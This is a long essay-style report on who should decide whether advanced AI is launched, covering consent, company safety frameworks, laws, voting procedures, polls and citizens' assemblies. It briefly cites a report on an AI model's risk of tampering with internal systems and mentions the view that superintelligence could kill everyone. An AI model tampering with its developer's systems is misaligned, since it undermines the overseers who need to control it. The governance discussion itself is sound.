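Several recent writers apply the consent argument to humanity as a whole rather than to each individual. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, reports that prominent researchers consider it an impermissible imposition to develop superintelligence without humanity's explicit consent. He cites Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, as well as Yudkowsky and Soares. *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, describes a handful of huge private companies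 racing each other to develop AGI. Consent is secondary for Yudkowsky and Soares, because they expect a superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone, including those who consented to it.

Häggström does not think the medical idea of informed consent suits large engineering projects. But he still thinks AI companies need "democratically legitimate collective consent" before going ahead. He argues that even if their plans succeed, the companies are likely to wreak havoc in every part of the labour market and transform the whole of society. This reason would apply even if there were no risk of extinction.

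The philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of freedom gives another reason that does not depend on the size of the risk. As Rost explains it, people are unfree if someone has unchecked power to interfere in their lives, even if that person never uses it. Rost is writing about a superintelligence that governs people, however kindly, but the same reasoning applies to a company that could launch one whenever it liked. Everyone else would be subject to the company's power even if it held back.

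Collective consent differs from ordinary consent because it can bind people who have not agreed. If 80 percent of the world's people approved a launch, more than 1.6 billion would still face a risk they had not accepted. Similarly, ten patients on a hospital ward cannot consent to an operation on an eleventh by voting for it. The solid majority that Häggström asks for could justify a launch to the people who voted no only if they had some other reason to accept the result, such as having had an equal say.

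They may well have such a reason. The eleventh patient can refuse the operation while the other ten have theirs, but a launch happens for everyone or for no one. Some people will get an outcome they refused whatever is decided, so a fair vote may be the most that anyone can offer them. Häggström thinks such a vote would require democratic elections with AI risk at the centre of the campaigns and a well-informed electorate, and in August 2025 he saw neither.

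## Who accepts the risk today, and what the public says

For now, a few executives at each company building advanced AI decide how much risk everyone else will bear, under rules that the companies wrote and can change. No country has voted on whether to launch the technology.

### How three companies decide

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework that lists the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards for each. One such ability is helping someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon. When a model has a listed ability, the company adds safeguards, and someone has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

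Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), staff write a risk report every three to six months and must explain in it why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the report is adequate and whether to go ahead. Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December.

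Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, normally hear about the decision afterwards. The company needs their approval only if it relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that its models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. Outside reviewers can read an almost complete version of the report and publish their criticisms, but they cannot block the decision. An outside review is compulsory if the Trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model past the policy's threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out important information.

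Anthropic also decides when a model has passed that threshold. It considers whether its models could replace all its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or whether AI is doubling the pace of AI progress or can be expected to. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic stated in a filing for investors that it had met the threshold, judging by what it expected from future models. A day earlier, the company had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true. But the judgement about Mythos 5.2 means that an outside review of that model is not compulsory unless the Trust asks for one.

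According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Since February 2026, Anthropic has promised to delay its most capable models only in certain situations, mainly when it clearly leads the field or when all its close competitors can show that their own models are safe. Otherwise it would "strongly consider" a pause. It argues that if it stopped alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. This is a reasonable strategy in a stag hunt, but in a close race with a careless rival neither condition holds, so the policy does not require Anthropic to wait.

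At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate decides whether to accept the risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model with a "High" ability needs safeguards before release, and one with a "Critical" ability needs them during development too. The chief executive can reject the recommendation of an internal Safety Advisory Group, and the board can reverse the chief executive's decision. OpenAI (2026) published a second framework in May to show how it complies with new laws, but still treats the older one as the foundation.

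OpenAI soon had to apply it. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced on 7 August that it could not rule out critical cyber abilities in an upcoming model, Astra. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of tests. It released GPT-6 Astra the following month. OpenAI deserves credit for telling the public so quickly, but it also judged the danger itself, chose the safeguards and decided they were good enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had complained that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because it does not specify how sure the company must be that its safeguards work.

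It is harder to tell who decides at Google DeepMind. Under version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that reaches a "critical capability level" needs a safety case, and the company may release it only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the residual risk acceptable. The section on governance is one paragraph long and names no post or committee. The critique *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the section thin. Risky uses of a model inside Google also need this approval, but developers can keep making the model more capable without it.

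| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Version 3.4, July 2026 | Version 2, April 2025 | Version 3.1, April 2026 |
| Who accepts the risk | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate | "The appropriate governance function" |
| Further check inside the company | Board and Trust, if marginal risk is a major argument | Board can reverse the decision | Legal, compliance and safety reviews |
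| Outsider with a veto | None | None | None |

All three companies may also consider what their rivals do. Google DeepMind may consider whether other public models are just as capable and less well protected. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. This makes sense for a single company, since holding back a model that adds nothing to the danger achieves little. But if ten new models each add 0.2 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, together they add about 2 points, which is all the risk that Scott Aaronson would accept, even though every company can truthfully claim that its own contribution was small.

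Outsiders also depend on the companies to find out what has gone wrong. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes an 11-month lapse that Anthropic disclosed in its own August risk report. In the same report, Anthropic revealed that staff were heavily using an unreleased model more capable than any it had released (SC Media, *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering*, 2026). A less candid company could have withheld both facts for longer.

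### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, gives them a way to comply. A company that signs it must define levels of risk for each danger, justify them and allow a safety margin. The company itself chooses how much risk is acceptable, and it may develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined that the risks are within that limit. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

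The Commission can sometimes overrule that choice. Since August 2026, it has had the power to fine developers and, if a model poses a serious systemic risk, to have it restricted, withdrawn or recalled. This is the nearest thing to an outside veto anywhere. But this power mainly covers models on the European market, and a recall would come too late if the launch could not be undone.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk and how they review their safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively themselves. They must also report serious incidents to the state, and they may not punish employees who warn of a catastrophic danger. Developers don't need the state's approval to release a model, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

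California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people in a single incident. Britain's safety regulator also uses 50 deaths as its reference point, but it sets a maximum yearly probability, which SB 53 does not. A developer could comply with SB 53 by publishing a very high risk limit and keeping to it, though it would have to defend that limit in public.

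### Why ten careful developers are riskier than one

Letting each developer decide whether to launch would be dangerous even if all of them were careful and honest, because one mistaken developer is enough to launch an unsafe system. Suppose ten developers could each launch a system that is in fact unsafe, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent, so the chance that at least one of them launches is about 40 percent.

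Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). When anyone can act alone, the most optimistic person decides for everybody and is also the most likely to have underestimated the danger. Each developer would have to reduce its error rate to about 0.5 percent to bring the combined chance back down to 5 percent.

It would be easier to make developers agree before anyone launches. The table assumes that each of them also has a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging a safe system to be dangerous:

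| Who must approve | Chance that an unsafe system is launched | Chance that a safe system is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one developer | 40% | Almost zero |
| Any two | 9% | Almost zero |
| Six of the ten | 0.0003% | 0.006% |
| All ten | Almost zero | 40% |

Even one second opinion removes most of the danger. Giving every developer a veto is too cautious, because the most pessimistic one then decides for everybody.

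The 40 percent figure is the chance of a launch given that the system is unsafe. If only one in five such systems were unsafe, the overall chance of an unsafe launch would be 8 percent. The 40 percent figure also assumes ten developers able to launch. With three, it falls to 14 percent.

The calculation fails most seriously when developers make the same mistakes, which is likely because they use similar methods and tests. Suppose a shared flaw in the tests leads every developer to approve an unsafe system 4 percent of the time, and each developer has a further 1 percent chance of making that mistake independently. Each one's error rate is still about 5 percent, and the chance that at least one launches falls to about 13 percent. But a majority vote would now approve an unsafe system 4 percent of the time instead of almost never. Voting protects people only if the voters have different evidence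 or different ways of judging it.

If other developers hold back from a launch that one developer thinks is safe, that developer should suspect that it has missed something. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend roughly this attitude. The clauses about rivals in the companies' frameworks have the opposite effect, because one company's mistaken release gives the others a reason to relax their standards.

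### Whether companies should set the pace

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, worries less about honest mistakes than about commercial ambition. He accepts that Dario Amodei believes what he writes about the dangers of AI, but thinks ambition comes first, because Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Two months later, Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time and raised more than $81 billion. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, report that the Center for AI Safety had released a statement the day before about the risks the company was taking. The statement now has more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates.

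Karpf doubts that outside evaluators with desks at Anthropic would change much. If the company's backers pay them as much as its engineers earn, he argues, they depend on the people they are supposed to check. If they earn a fifth as much for similar work, they will eventually apply for jobs there. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed. Anthropic's policy on reviewers of its risk reports meets part of this objection. It excludes anyone with a financial interest in the company or a close personal relationship with someone who works there, but it does not address reviewers who hope to work there later.

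Amodei replies that good practices spread because AI companies compete for staff as well as customers. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to explain their choice to the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". He also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

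His evidence is his own experience of hiring, but the mechanism is believable for improvements that take little effort, such as a better test. It is less convincing for a year's delay, because a rival would have to give up far more to copy it.

Amodei and Karpf disagree less than they seem to. Amodei now wants a law that would let the government or licensed testers block a model, and Anthropic concedes in its own policy that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to judge every developer's safety arguments. Karpf's remaining complaint is that Amodei supports only rules that help Anthropic. It is hard to tell whether a speed limit would help Anthropic. It would hurt the leading company most if rivals could use the time to catch up, but it would protect that company's lead if everyone had to slow down equally. That is a good reason for someone other than the leading company to write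 the rules.

### Advice for people inside the companies

Meanwhile, employees have to decide what they are willing to help with. Saunders, the former OpenAI researcher, drew up eight principles for them, which come to this:

1. Seek the broadest and most legitimate authority that the circumstances allow.
2. Impose significant risks on others only with overwhelming evidence of net benefit.
3. If you are racing, decide in advance what would make you stop.
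4. Find out how close the race really is.
5. Compare the harm if your rival wins with the danger of racing.
6. Make a serious attempt at alternatives, such as negotiation.
7. Don't give power to people or structures that nobody can hold to account.
8. Notice when you can no longer keep to your principles.

At a minimum, he wants people without a conflict of interest to take part in the decision under the first principle. He counts more than owning shares as a conflict, because he thinks someone who has spent years trying to make a system safe also finds it hard to think critically about how it could still go wrong. None of the three frameworks gives people without such conflicts a vote by default, although Anthropic's trustees come close when the decision concerns marginal risk.

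Saunders began thinking about these principles when OpenAI was drafting its first Preparedness Framework. The draft did not rule out releasing a model that the company had rated Critical, meaning a danger to humanity as a whole. A senior executive asked, in effect, whether people couldn't imagine a situation where they would want to release one. Saunders and several colleagues objected, and OpenAI promised not to release such models unless it could first reduce the risk. He gives the company some credit for that, but was still uncomfortable that the chief executive could overrule the safety advisers.

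He was more alarmed by the agreements that OpenAI gave departing employees, who could lose shares worth millions of dollars if they criticised the company. A safety adviser who disagreed with a release could have been fired and then silenced. OpenAI dropped the threat after it became public. Anthropic's current policy bans agreements that would stop people from raising safety concerns.

Saunders thinks the safest default for people who can no longer keep to their principles is to leave. Leaving protects their integrity but can make their company's decisions worse. He reports that many, perhaps all, of those who argued against releasing Critical systems have since left OpenAI.

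### Attempts to move the decision

Politicians, courts and campaigners all tried to take the decision away from the companies in the second half of 2026, but none had succeeded by early December.

Perrigo (2026) reported in September, in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, that bills in the United States and the United Kingdom sought to ban superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, that month. It would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. The magazine Reason objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill would also cover existing systems. In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that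 builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

The White House took a much softer approach. Its September accord with six companies commits them to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* notes that the accord creates no legally binding rules, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the administration was considering whether to give it legal force. As it stands, the accord adds people to check the companies' decisions but gives none of them the right to reject those decisions.

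On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Even if the plaintiffs won, a court in a state with about half a percent of the world's people would have decided for everyone. It would at least have heard both sides in public, which the companies do not offer to do.

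International efforts have produced declarations. On 9 November, six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents. The signatories set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). His request is not binding, but it is the only one of these efforts addressed to every government.

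### What people say when asked

The best-known poll on superintelligence comes from the Future of Life Institute, which surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Hardin reports in the institute's press release that 64 percent thought nobody should develop superintelligence "until there is scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable". On a separate question, 73 percent supported robust regulation. Five percent supported the status quo of unregulated development.

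The institute's fuller account of the results shows that the 64 percent also includes people who think nobody should ever develop superintelligence. The figure therefore combines people who might agree to a launch if scientists declared a system safe with people who never would.

The institute's leaders then claimed more than the poll showed. Max Tegmark inferred from the 5 percent that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which counts everyone who was unsure as an opponent. Anthony Aguirre complained that AI developers had not asked humanity for permission and added, "We did – and they think it's unacceptable." But the institute had asked only 2,000 people, all in the United States, which has about 4 percent of the world's population.

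A campaign group's poll deserves some suspicion, but independent polls also show that the public is worried. NBC News polled 1,000 registered American voters between 27 February and 3 March 2026, and 57 percent thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, while 34 percent thought the opposite. The question was about AI in general, so the result is weak evidence of what voters think about superintelligence or a ban.

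Public opinion about AI differs widely between countries. *How People Around the World View AI* (Pew Research Center, 2025) reports a survey of more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries. Respondents said whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The median shares across countries were 34 percent more concerned, 16 percent more excited and 42 percent equally both. Half of Americans were more concerned, compared with 16 percent of South Koreans, so using American opinion to represent the world would overstate how worried people are.

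Support also depends on how the question is worded. In April 2023, the polling company YouGov asked Americans about a six-month pause on some AI research, and told them that more than a thousand technology leaders had called for one. Between 58 and 61 percent supported it, depending on the version of the question. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked about 2,400 Americans a similar question that month but added that other technology leaders disagreed, and 51 percent supported the pause. Chance typically shifts a result from a sample of 2,000 people by about two points either way, so the extra sentence probably had an effect several times larger than that.

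Mentioning a drawback does not always reduce support. In spring 2025, Gallup asked Americans to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if that slowed development, and developing AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9 percent chose speed. Slower development is an abstract drawback, though. People might answer differently if the question mentioned patients dying while they waited for a cure, or if it gave a 10 percent chance of extinction.

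Even a perfectly worded poll would not amount to consent. A woman who tells a pollster that she supports a launch has not agreed to be exposed to it, just as telling a pollster that she approves of surgery would not give a surgeon permission to operate on her. She may have thought about the question for ten seconds, and she cannot consent for the people who disagreed with her.

A poll is not a decision either, because the pollster chooses the question and options, nobody has to act on the result, and no one is accountable if it turns out badly. Voters in a referendum, by contrast, know that their answer will count and have usually heard weeks of argument before voting.

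Polls are still useful for testing claims about what the public wants. If a company claimed that Americans had accepted the risk of superintelligence, the 64 percent would be good evidence against it, whatever the poll's exact wording. But 64 percent in favour would be much weaker evidence that a company had permission to launch, because permission has to come from people who know what they are agreeing to and whose answer the company must obey.

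## What a representative global decision would require

Before humanity could vote on whether to launch advanced AI, someone would have to decide who may vote. The voters can't decide this themselves, because that vote would already need an electorate.

### Who has to be included

In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the philosopher Robert Goodin defends the all-affected principle, under which everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Suppose a town votes on whether to dam a river. Farmers downstream would lose their water, so they should vote too. But if the town rejects the dam, the farmers lose nothing, so nobody can tell who is affected until the votes are counted. Goodin would therefore include everyone whom any possible result would affect.

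He saw that this would give almost everyone on Earth a say in almost everything, which is unworkable for decisions such as whether to build a dam. It is much less strange for advanced AI, because all 8.2 billion people have a stake in the decision. A launch could kill or cure any of them, and a refusal to launch could leave any of them to die of a disease that AI might have cured.

Under the rival all-subjected principle, only people bound by a rule should have a say in it. American interest rates affect Mexicans, but Mexicans don't have to obey the American central bank, so they get no vote on its policies. Similarly, an American law permitting an AI launch binds hardly anyone outside the United States, so only Americans would need a say in it. But everyone would need a say in a worldwide ban on large computing clusters, because it would bind them all. The principle would therefore require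 the world's permission to stop a launch but not to carry one out, which is odd because a failed launch would kill people outside the United States too.

A defender of the principle can reply that a superintelligence might end up governing everyone, and that people should have a say over whatever will rule them. Both principles would then require a worldwide electorate. But the reply depends on a forecast of what a superintelligence would do, and it is less convincing for an AGI only about as capable as skilled people.

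Some philosophers would also give more votes to people with more at stake, but that seems very hard to do here. A four-year-old could lose eighty years of life if the launch fails, while her great-grandmother has only a few years to lose and perhaps centuries to gain if it succeeds. Deciding whose stake is larger would mean settling much of what the vote is about. Equal votes are therefore the safest default, though someone would still have to vote on behalf of young children.

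### Four ways to decide

The obvious place for states to vote is the UN General Assembly, where India and China have about 35 percent of the world's people but only 2 of the 193 votes. The General Assembly decides important questions by a two-thirds majority. If every state took part, the 129 smallest, with about 8 percent of the world's people, could approve a launch, and the 65 smallest, with about 1 percent, could block one. Governments cast these votes, and many do not answer to their people. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research group that rates political systems, estimated that 72 percent of the world's population lived under autocracies in 2024.

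A world referendum would count people instead. India's 2024 general election, the largest ever held, took six weeks and had an electorate of about 970 million. A referendum of all the world's adults would have an electorate six times as large. Each voter would know that one vote among billions almost never changes a result, so few would have much reason to spend weeks studying AI safety before voting.

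Members of a citizens' assembly do have a reason to study, because each of them has a real share of the decision. Organisers choose them by lot so that they mirror the population. For a question with two answers, the 95 percent margin of error of a random sample of n people is at most

1.96 × √(0.25/n).

The margin of error for a random sample is about 10 percentage points with 100 people, 3 points with 1,000 and 1 point with 10,000. The size of the population hardly affects it, so 1,000 people can represent the whole world about as accurately as they can represent Belgium.

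A three-point margin of error is small enough when one side has a large majority. But if 52 percent of the world favoured a launch, there would be about a 10 percent chance that fewer than half of 1,000 randomly chosen members did. With 100 members, the chance would be about 31 percent. A small country would also usually have no members. Fiji, with about 900,000 people, would have none in about nine out of ten assemblies of 1,000.

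A treaty among the leading powers would be the least representative of the four. The United States and China together have about 21 percent of the world's people, and India would have no say unless they invited it. But those two governments could enforce their agreement. Other countries can also join such a treaty later. Three powers negotiated the nuclear test ban of 1963, and more than a hundred other countries soon signed it, although they had to accept the terms those three had written.

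| Procedure | Weight of India and China | Who speaks for an ordinary person | Power to enforce the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote of states | 1% of votes | Her government | Little |
| World referendum | About 35% of votes | She does | None of its own |
| Citizens' assembly | About 35% of seats | People like her, chosen by lot | None of its own |
| Treaty among leading powers | China is one of the few; India depends on an invitation | Her government, if it takes part | Strong |

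The only procedure that comes with the power to carry out a decision excludes most people, so any serious plan would probably have to combine it with the procedures that count people equally.

### How large a majority

Simple majority rule is the natural starting point. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only rule for choosing between two options that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and lets one voter's change of mind break a tie. A two-thirds requirement favours one option, so anyone who proposes it has to explain why that option deserves an advantage.

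Repeated votes on whether to launch advanced AI favor a launch, because a single approval is enough, however many times people have voted to wait. Suppose people vote every year, and each year there is a 10 percent chance that support for a launch rises above half, perhaps because a new drug has raised hopes. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one approval within ten years is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65 percent, even though most people oppose a launch most of the time. If approval required two successful votes in a row, the chance would fall to about 8 percent. Sweden protects its constitution this way, by requiring parliament to pass an amendment twice, with a general election in between.

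The stakes give a second reason for a higher bar. Suppose that imposing the risk on one person who refuses it is w times as bad as making one willing person wait. If f is the share of people in favour, a launch does more good than harm by this measure only when f > w(1 − f), which means

f > w/(1 + w).

If the two wrongs are equally bad, the bar is one half. It rises to two thirds if w is 2 and to 90 percent if w is 9. Irreversibility raises w, since a launch can't be undone, but if the vote is to wait, the losing side can ask again next year. Some patients will die before then, though, so w should be lower if many people are dying of things that a safe AI could prevent.

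The two-thirds requirement should apply to approving a launch, however the ballot question is phrased. If the ballot asked whether to ban a launch, and a ban needed two thirds of the vote, a little over a third of voters could allow the launch.

A veto for every state would go too far. Poland's old parliament allowed any member to end a session and cancel everything it had passed, and by the eighteenth century it could barely legislate. If each of 193 governments had an independent 2 percent chance of refusing even an excellent proposal, the chance that at least one refused would be 98 percent. If only five governments had vetoes, that chance would fall to about 10 percent, but those five would have a power that other governments lacked.

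Another option is to count both states and people, as the European Union does for most of its laws. A proposal there needs the support of 55 percent of member states, which must contain 65 percent of the population. Worldwide, that would mean 107 states with about 5.3 billion people, so neither many small countries nor a few large ones could approve a launch alone.

### Whether a majority can bind people who refuse

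A majority vote could bind the people who refuse the risk only if it gave them a reason to accept the result.

People who lose a national election usually have three reasons to accept the result. They had an equal vote, the country can have only one government at a time, and they may win next time. A fair world vote on launching advanced AI would preserve the first two reasons but not the third, because a failed launch leaves nobody to hold another election.

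There are also some things a majority may not take from a minority, even by a fair vote. Almost nobody thinks a referendum could authorise the government to kill a tenth of the population by lottery. Launching an AI with a 10 percent risk of killing everyone has the same number of expected deaths. The majority would share the danger, which shows that they are sincere, but being willing to risk their own lives doesn't give them the right to risk other people's.

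Governments build dams and nuclear reactors despite objections from people who live nearby, and few people would give each objector a veto. The risks to the objectors are small, and they get electricity too. So a majority could plausibly be justified in imposing a risk on a minority if the risk were no larger than those governments already impose and the minority were guaranteed a share of the benefits. This argument could support a risk up to about Britain's usual limit of 1 in 10,000 a year. It is much harder to see how any majority could justify imposing a risk of several percent.

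A vote to wait would bind its losers too, but it needs less justification as long as they can still win a later vote.

### What makes a global body legitimate

The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed standards for international bodies in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). They thought that full global democracy was unachievable for now, but that agreement among governments was not enough, because many governments don't represent their people. They settled on a standard between the two:

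- Democratic states continue to consent to the body.
- It does not violate basic human rights.
- It provides benefits that no feasible alternative would provide.
- It keeps to its own rules and pursues the goals it claims to have.
- It gives outsiders the information they need to check all this, and they can challenge its goals as well as its conduct.

A US-Chinese council that halted dangerous training runs would provide benefits that no one else could. But it would fall short if most other democracies objected or if it kept its inspections secret. A consultation run by an AI company would struggle to meet the last two conditions unless outsiders could see how the company drew its conclusions from people's answers.

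Buchanan and Keohane's conditions don't include a world vote, so a body could meet their standard for legitimacy while giving no direct say to most of the people Goodin would include. They had in mind institutions such as the World Trade Organization, which make many decisions and can correct bad ones. People can judge whether such a body follows its own rules by watching it for several years. A body set up for a single irreversible decision has no record to judge, which is a reason to create it early and let it handle smaller questions first.

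Even a perfectly legitimate body can be wrong. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet showed that when voters judge independently, adding more of them makes the majority more reliable if each is more likely to be right than wrong, and less reliable if each is more likely to be wrong. If 1,001 voters each have a 51 percent chance of being right, the majority is right about 74 percent of the time, and with 100,001 voters it is almost always right. If each voter has only a 49 percent chance, the majority of 1,001 is right about 26 percent of the time, and the majority of 100,001 is almost never right.

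In 427 BC, the citizens of Athens voted to execute every man in Mytilene, a city that had rebelled, and sent a ship with the order. They regretted the decision overnight, voted again the next day and sent a second ship, which arrived just in time to stop the executions. Both votes followed the usual Athenian procedure, but the people of Mytilene, who were more affected than the Athenians, had no say in either. If a launch of advanced AI failed, a second vote would come too late to reverse it.

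### Plans for asking the world

The most detailed plan comes from Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, an essay published in August 2026. She proposes three tiers:

1. Within months, the big AI companies use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do for them, what it should never do, and who should govern it. AI models then draft a statement of what most people would accept, broken down by region so that real disagreements remain visible.
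2. People discuss the draft with each other online, in real time, with AI systems as facilitators. They correct what the models wrote.
3. Over several years, countries hold citizens' assemblies, combined with referendums where possible. A final global assembly, ideally convened by the UN, then approves, amends or replaces the earlier drafts.

Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) made the case for randomly chosen citizens in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*. Landemore would prefer to begin with people meeting in person, but she starts with chatbots because she thinks there may not be time for anything slower, and because no government has ever been in touch with as many people at once as chatbots are. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June.

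A billion users is only an eighth of humanity, and a large sample is not necessarily representative. In 1936, the American magazine Literary Digest collected more than two million postal ballots and predicted that Franklin Roosevelt would lose the presidential election with 43 percent of the vote. He won with 61 percent. The magazine had taken its addresses largely from telephone directories and car registrations, and neither the people on those lists nor those who replied were typical of voters.

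Landemore concedes that her first draft of principles would have limited legitimacy. She replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and later generations built on those constitutions and corrected the exclusion. This is a fair defence of principles, which people can keep amending, but it would not justify launching advanced AI, which later generations may be unable to undo.

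Her plan would not decide whether to launch a system in any case. She compares its result to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which gained influence over decades as governments and campaigners invoked it. A vote on launching would have to approve or reject a particular system at a stated level of risk.

The global assembly that Landemore and Audrey Tang proposed the following month is closer to that. It would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both the AI companies and national governments, so that rivals who would slow down if they trusted each other could all trust the assembly. This independence is hard to reconcile with the August plan, in which the companies run the first tier. Independence would also be hard to achieve, because an assembly of 1,000 people from every continent needs money, translators and visas, and companies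 and governments are the most likely sources of all three.

In 2024, two nonprofits, Connected by Data and the Iswe Foundation, set out five less ambitious options: an independent global assembly on AI, a citizens' review of the international AI summits and scientific reports, a series of local dialogues around the world, an online process for pooling people's views, and the addition of AI to deliberations on other subjects. Only the global assembly looks much like a body that could make a decision, since the others would pass opinions to the people who decide.

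The same circle of organisers now wants to connect such exercises to diplomacy. Davies, in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, asks governments to create "docking points" where officials have to hear and consider citizens' conclusions. He is thinking of the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the AI summit in Geneva in 2027. The first Global Dialogue, in July 2026, drew delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, so citizens would have a large audience at a meeting of that size, although they would not have a vote.

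### What happened when organisers tried it

The first global citizens' assembly met online in 2021 to discuss how humanity could address the climate crisis fairly and effectively. An algorithm picked 100 points on the map, weighted by population, and they fell in 49 countries. Local organisations recruited several people near each point, and a second lottery chose one person per point. China and India got 18 seats each. The members spent 68 hours over 11 weeks listening to experts, discussing what they had heard and writing a declaration for COP26, that year's UN climate conference.

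Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023) evaluated the assembly in *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*. The members matched the world's population well by sex, age and education; about a third had never attended school or had left before they were twelve. The lottery was not fully random, because some recruiters turned to friends and acquaintances. One recruiter in a Latin American city considered it too dangerous to approach strangers in the street. The lottery also selected nobody from the Bahamas, Haiti or the Pacific islands, which are among the places most exposed to climate change.

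The most important finding for AI is that the discussion was less varied than the group. Nearly a third of the members had told recruiters that climate change was not a global crisis, yet neither denial nor deep criticism of capitalism featured in the sessions that the evaluators studied. The evaluators suspect that the experts had narrowed the debate, since the advisory committee had favoured measures that were possible within five years over ideas such as deliberately shrinking the economy. Members often saw the facilitators as teachers and each other as classmates. They also had little chance to question the experts, who had recorded their talks in advance.

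The same thing could easily happen in an assembly on AI. If every expert assumed that somebody will build superintelligence soon, the members might spend eleven weeks discussing how to build it without asking whether to build it. Organisers could reduce this risk by inviting experts who disagree, having them answer questions live, and letting members call their own witnesses.

Curato and colleagues call the assembly a potential player in climate politics, but found that it struggled to influence the negotiations. Curato had chaired one of the assembly's advisory committees. The team deliberately interviewed disadvantaged members, so members with good internet connections and quiet homes may have had fewer difficulties than the interviews suggest.

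A much larger exercise followed in December 2022, when Meta brought together 6,488 people from 32 countries to discuss bullying in its virtual-reality worlds. They met online in small groups and questioned experts. *Metaverse Community Forum*, a report by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, concludes that global deliberation is "entirely feasible". The lab helped run the forum, so it is not a neutral judge, but the turnout supports its conclusion as far as logistics are concerned. In 2023, Meta and the lab held another forum on how AI chatbots should treat their users, with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, according to the lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*. They recorded participants' opinions before and after the discussions, which ordinary polls cannot do.

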